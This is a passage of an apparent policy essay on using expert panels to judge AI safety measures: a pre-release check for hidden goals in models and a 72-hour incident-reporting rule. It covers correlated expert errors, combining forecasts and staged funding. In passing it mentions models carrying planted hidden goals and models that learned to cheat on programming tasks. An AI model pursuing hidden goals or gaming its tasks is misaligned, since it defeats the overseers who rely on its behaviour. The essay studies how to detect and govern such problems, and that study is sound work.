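| Would harm fall? | Interpretability researchers, reported separately from the forecasters | No method finds a qualified person | A lottery gives the check to half of all developers. By what percentage would their serious incidents fall over five years? |

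Reasonable people could make several of these choices differently. Current release staff know today's practice better than former staff do, but their employers have a stake in the answer. A foundation could interview current staff for facts and have the forecasters turn those facts into probabilities. It could also bar interpretability researchers from judging their own kind of method. The panel above includes them because seed questions can show how well they judge this link, and because the medical grant studies suggest that excluding insiders reduces accuracy.

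The last row is the most debatable. It seems better for the foundation to collect some estimates and label them as guesses than to leave the row blank, because anyone who approves the grant is implicitly assuming that harm would fall by enough to justify it. The case for leaving it blank rests on Morgan's warning, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, that people can know a lot about a topic and still have little basis for predicting it, especially where human behaviour determines the outcome.

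### A panel for the 72-hour reporting rule

A legislature thinking of copying New York's rule needs a different panel, made up of 11 specialists and three forecasters. The forecasters work as they do on the first panel.

| Link | Specialists | How to find them | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rule detect what it should? | Two lawyers who study reporting duties; two aviation accident investigators; two governance researchers | Law journals; names in official accident reports; publication search | Of the 20 most serious AI incidents that became public in the past two years, how many would the definition cover? |
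| Would developers adopt it? | Two officials who receive reports of data breaches; two people who have handled incidents at AI companies | Nomination by agencies; referrals | Of the incidents that qualify in the first year, what share would developers report within 72 hours? |
| Could someone evade it? | An economist who studies regulation; the lawyers | Search for work on late notification; court records | What share of qualifying incidents would developers class as something milder or fail to investigate? |
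| Would it change a decision about a model? | The investigators; the officials | As above | What share of reports would lead the developer or the state to do something it would not otherwise have done? |
| Would harm fall? | The governance researchers, reported separately from the forecasters | No method finds a qualified person | A lottery decides which developers the rule covers. By what percentage would their serious incidents fall over five years? |

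The panelists from AI companies don't answer the question about evasion, because their colleagues would be the ones evading. A stricter legislature would call them only as witnesses.

Unlike a foundation, lawmakers also have to agree on the panel. They could let each party nominate one of the two governance researchers and choose everyone else by experience. That might make both parties more willing to accept the results, but it would probably also create a disagreement in the last row. An open call with published criteria would avoid this but would attract people who already care strongly about the rule.

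### Wording the questions

Panelists answer every question with a number because words are too vague. Morgan reports that when members of a science advisory committee at the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on "likely", the lowest probability they thought it could mean varied by a factor of about 10,000. Morgan also advises interviewers to ask for the highest and lowest plausible values first and the best estimate last, since people tend to stay too close to the first number they give.

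Questions about quantities need extra care. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the probability that a step in an attack would succeed. One expert, asked how much AI would raise a figure, gave an answer that was a third of the starting value, apparently because they had overlooked it. Organisers should print the starting value beside each question and query any answer that contradicts it.

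Reviewers should answer in private before they talk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses this order, with experts estimating each number in its models, then discussing and revising their estimates. If reviewers talked first, their answers might converge without becoming more accurate. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites research in which social influence had this effect on people's estimates.

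### Why ten similar reviewers count as about three

Both panels use a few people of each kind because reviewers with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. Let *r* be the correlation between two reviewers' errors. It is 0 if one person's error tells you nothing about the other's, and 1 if their errors always rise and fall together. If each of *n* reviewers has an error with variance *v*, the average of their answers has an error with variance:

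v × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

A smaller panel of fully independent reviewers would be just as precise. Its size is the *effective number* of reviewers, a formula that follows from the "design effect" Kish described in 1965:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Reviewers | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

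If reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.3, going from ten reviewers to twenty adds the equivalent of less than a third of an independent reviewer. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) explains why by splitting the error of an average into a part from individual mistakes, which shrinks as experts join, and a part from correlation, which stays the same.

Adding a different kind of reviewer helps more. Suppose a foundation replaces five of ten interpretability researchers with security engineers. The engineers' errors correlate at 0.3 with one another's but only at 0.1 with the researchers'. The panel of ten then counts as 3.7 independent researchers, more than a panel of twenty interpretability researchers would. This assumes that the engineers are as good at the question as the researchers. If the variance of the engineers' errors were twice as large, the mixed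 panel would count as only 2.5 independent researchers, slightly worse than the original ten. Variety is therefore a poor reason to put someone on a link they know little about.

AI reviewers are a cheap way to enlarge a panel, but they also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged the same items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

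Human experts' errors correlate too, but how much varies by panel. Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, examined a large collection of studies held at Delft University of Technology and found that in those where experts' judgements were correlated, methods that accounted for the correlation produced better forecasts.

A foundation could use seed questions to estimate roughly how correlated its reviewers' errors are. With 15 questions, a measured correlation of 0.3 between two people is compatible with a true value from about −0.25 to 0.7. The foundation would do better to assume some correlation and keep each group small.

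*The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* reports a similar conclusion, based on the judgement of a panel of experienced organisers. They recommended at least six experts and thought the benefit of adding more began to drop off beyond 12. By that standard, the panel for the check is too small at two of its first four links, which have only five reviewers each, including the forecasters. A foundation with more money should add reviewers to those two links before it adds a fourth interpretability researcher.

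### Combining the answers

Equal weights are the simplest way to combine answers, and they are hard to beat when organisers know little about reviewers' skill. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* explains that estimating skill and correlation introduces its own errors.

If organisers use a simple average, they should average the probabilities that the experts give to each possible value, rather than the ends of the experts' ranges. Cooke and colleagues give the example of two experts, one with a range of 0 to 1 and the other with a range of 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range and includes no value that either thought likely. Averaging the probabilities spreads the combined answer from 0 to 11.

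The difference can be large. Cooke and colleagues describe 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their combined distribution was close to 200.

Weighting reviewers by their answers to seed questions helps most when one reviewer is outstanding. In Cooke and colleagues' data, this method scored about twice as high as equal weighting on fresh questions in the studies where the best expert received all the weight, and 1.4 times as high in the others. A foundation could weight reviewers this way for detecting planted goals, but not for the last link, which has no seed questions.

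The third option is to report each group's judgements separately. Morgan generally prefers to show the range of judgements, because a combined answer may not represent anyone's view if experts have different models of how the world works. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, likewise suggests examining how each school's answers would change the assessment.

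*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) takes the opposite position, that the goal of consulting experts is a single probability distribution. Its model links many uncertain quantities and needs one input for each. A regulator that must act when risk crosses a fixed threshold also needs one number. But a foundation or legislature can read two numbers, and seeing only one loses a lot of information. In the forecasts Murphy and colleagues collected, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation, and uncertainty within each expert's own forecasts accounted for the other 49%.

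### An average that hides a split

Suppose six interpretability researchers and six forecasters consider a method that finds nine out of ten planted goals. The foundation asks them how likely the method is to also find most goals that nobody planted.

| Group | Answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 70%, 75%, 80%, 80%, 85%, 90% | 80% |
| Forecasters | 10%, 15%, 20%, 20%, 25%, 30% | 20% |
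| Everyone | | 50% |

The average of 50% reflects disagreement rather than shared uncertainty, since none of the twelve gave an answer between 30% and 70%. Suppose the grant costs $5 million and the foundation values success at $12 million. The foundation should then fund it if the probability of success is above 5 ÷ 12, or about 42%, so the average would lead it to approve a grant that half the panel considers a clear mistake.

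If the panel's answers were weighted using seed questions, the decision would depend on which questions the organisers had chosen. If the questions were about planted goals, the researchers might get 80% of the weight, and the combined answer would be 68%. If they were about whether laboratory results hold up in practice, the forecasters might get 70% of the weight, and the combined answer would be 38%.

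The foundation should report both averages and ask each group for its reasons, so that a disagreement about a number leads to a claim someone could test. The researchers might believe that planted and unplanned goals leave similar traces in a network. The forecasters might have started from the fact that many detection methods have failed outside the laboratory.

If the foundation needs a single number, it should average within each group first and then across groups, as *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* recommends when experts form separate, independent clusters. Otherwise the larger group has more influence simply because it has more members. With nine researchers at 80% and three forecasters at 20%, a simple average would be 65%, even though the extra researchers add no new arguments.

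### Multiplying the links into one number

Multiplying the probabilities for all the links is also tempting, because the product would show how weak the whole chain is and where improvement would help most. If the panel puts the first four links of the check at 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, the chance that all four hold is 30%. Raising the weakest link to 90% would increase that to 45%, whereas making the strongest link certain would increase it only to 34%.

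Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one assumes that the earlier links hold, but reviewers often don't make that assumption or don't apply it consistently. Suppose they say that half of developers would adopt the check and that half would delay a release after a bad result. Multiplying gives 25%, but the right answer is 50% if the same cautious companies would do both, and zero if companies would adopt the check only because they meant to ignore it.

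Jackson and colleagues write that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. Five parameters form ten pairs that might be related, and ten parameters form 45. The questions in the two panels avoid part of this problem by specifying the conditions. For example, former release staff consider only the developers that would adopt the check.

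Critics of such calculations, who call the problem the "multiple-stage fallacy", also point out that people are reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%. If nobody goes above 90%, the estimate for a chain of five links can't exceed 59%, and dividing the same measure into ten links lowers that limit to 35%. An opponent could make any proposal look hopeless by splitting it into enough links. A measure can also work in a way the chain omits, for instance if developers train their models more carefully because they expect a check.

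Multiplying can make a split panel's results even worse. Suppose one group gives each of four links a probability of 90% and the other gives each 30%. The first group's product is 66% and the second's is about 1%. Averaging these products gives 33%, but averaging the groups' answers on each link and then multiplying gives 13%. Morgan warns against feeding combined judgements into non-linear models, and a product of several probabilities is a non-linear model.

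A foundation should therefore multiply probabilities only within one group's or one forecaster's answers, and stop before the last link. It can then ask the same people directly how likely it is that the first four links all hold. If someone's probabilities multiply to 15% but their direct answer is 40%, they have probably misjudged a link or thought of another route, and should explain which.

The total may not matter much for choosing between proposals. Jackson and colleagues note that models with very different estimates can still rank the same measure higher. If researchers give the check 40% and a rival 25%, while forecasters give them 8% and 5%, both groups prefer the check. They may still disagree about whether either is worth the money.

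### When the panel splits or nobody can judge

A small trial could help settle the twelve reviewers' disagreement about goals that nobody planted. Researchers could collect models that had accidentally learned an unwanted goal, such as cheating on programming tasks, and whose behaviour later revealed it. The team would examine these models without seeing the behavioural evidence. The trial wouldn't cover goals that never show in behaviour, but it would address the disagreement more directly than another trial with planted goals.

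The trial's value depends on how reliably it would settle the dispute. Suppose it costs $300,000 and the foundation thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right.

| Choice | Average net benefit |
|---|---|
| Pay the full grant now | $1.0 million |
| Run a trial that always shows which group is right | $2.0 million |
| Run a trial that shows this three times out of four | $1.1 million |

The perfect trial doubles the expected benefit because the foundation doesn't make the grant whenever the forecasters are right. The less reliable trial barely repays its cost, so a foundation should put some effort into the trial's design.

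Reviewers should write down how each possible result would change their answers before they see the results, which makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for such statements before they saw the results of the laboratory trial with novices. The range of forecasts of biological risk narrowed notably after people had seen the results and one another's forecasts. Either could have caused the change, so a foundation should show its panel the trial results first and collect new answers before anyone sees the others' answers.

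No affordable trial will show whether catastrophic harm would fall, but the foundation can pay in stages so that it loses little if an earlier step fails. It might pay $300,000 for the trial, another $1.2 million once two developers have agreed in writing to give access, and the remaining $3.5 million once they have said what they would do after a bad result. If there is a 40% chance that no developer agrees, stopping after the trial would save $4.7 million in that case, or about $1.9 million on average.

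A legislature can do something similar by making the reporting rule expire after three years unless lawmakers renew it. Lawmakers would learn little about those three years if the state published only anonymised totals, as New York plans to do, so a state that copies the rule could require summaries of individual incidents after a delay.

When two measures depend equally on a link that nobody can judge, the one that is easier to reverse has an advantage. Suppose a law requiring every model to pass the check before release would do 10 units of good if it worked and 8 units of harm if it didn't, because companies and auditors would have built their procedures around it. A reporting rule would do 7 units of good or 2 of harm. At even odds, the law's average benefit is 1 unit and the rule's is 2.5. The law becomes the better choice only if lawmakers are more than two thirds sure that both would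 work.

This kind of caution has a drawback, since the delay could allow a catastrophe, which can't be reversed either. Morgan also allows for urgency, arguing that consulting experts is no substitute for research but can help when a decision has to be made before the research is done. If the panel thinks serious harm could occur within the three years that a trial and a staged grant would take, the foundation may do better to fund a larger first stage and accept that it will waste more money if the check fails.
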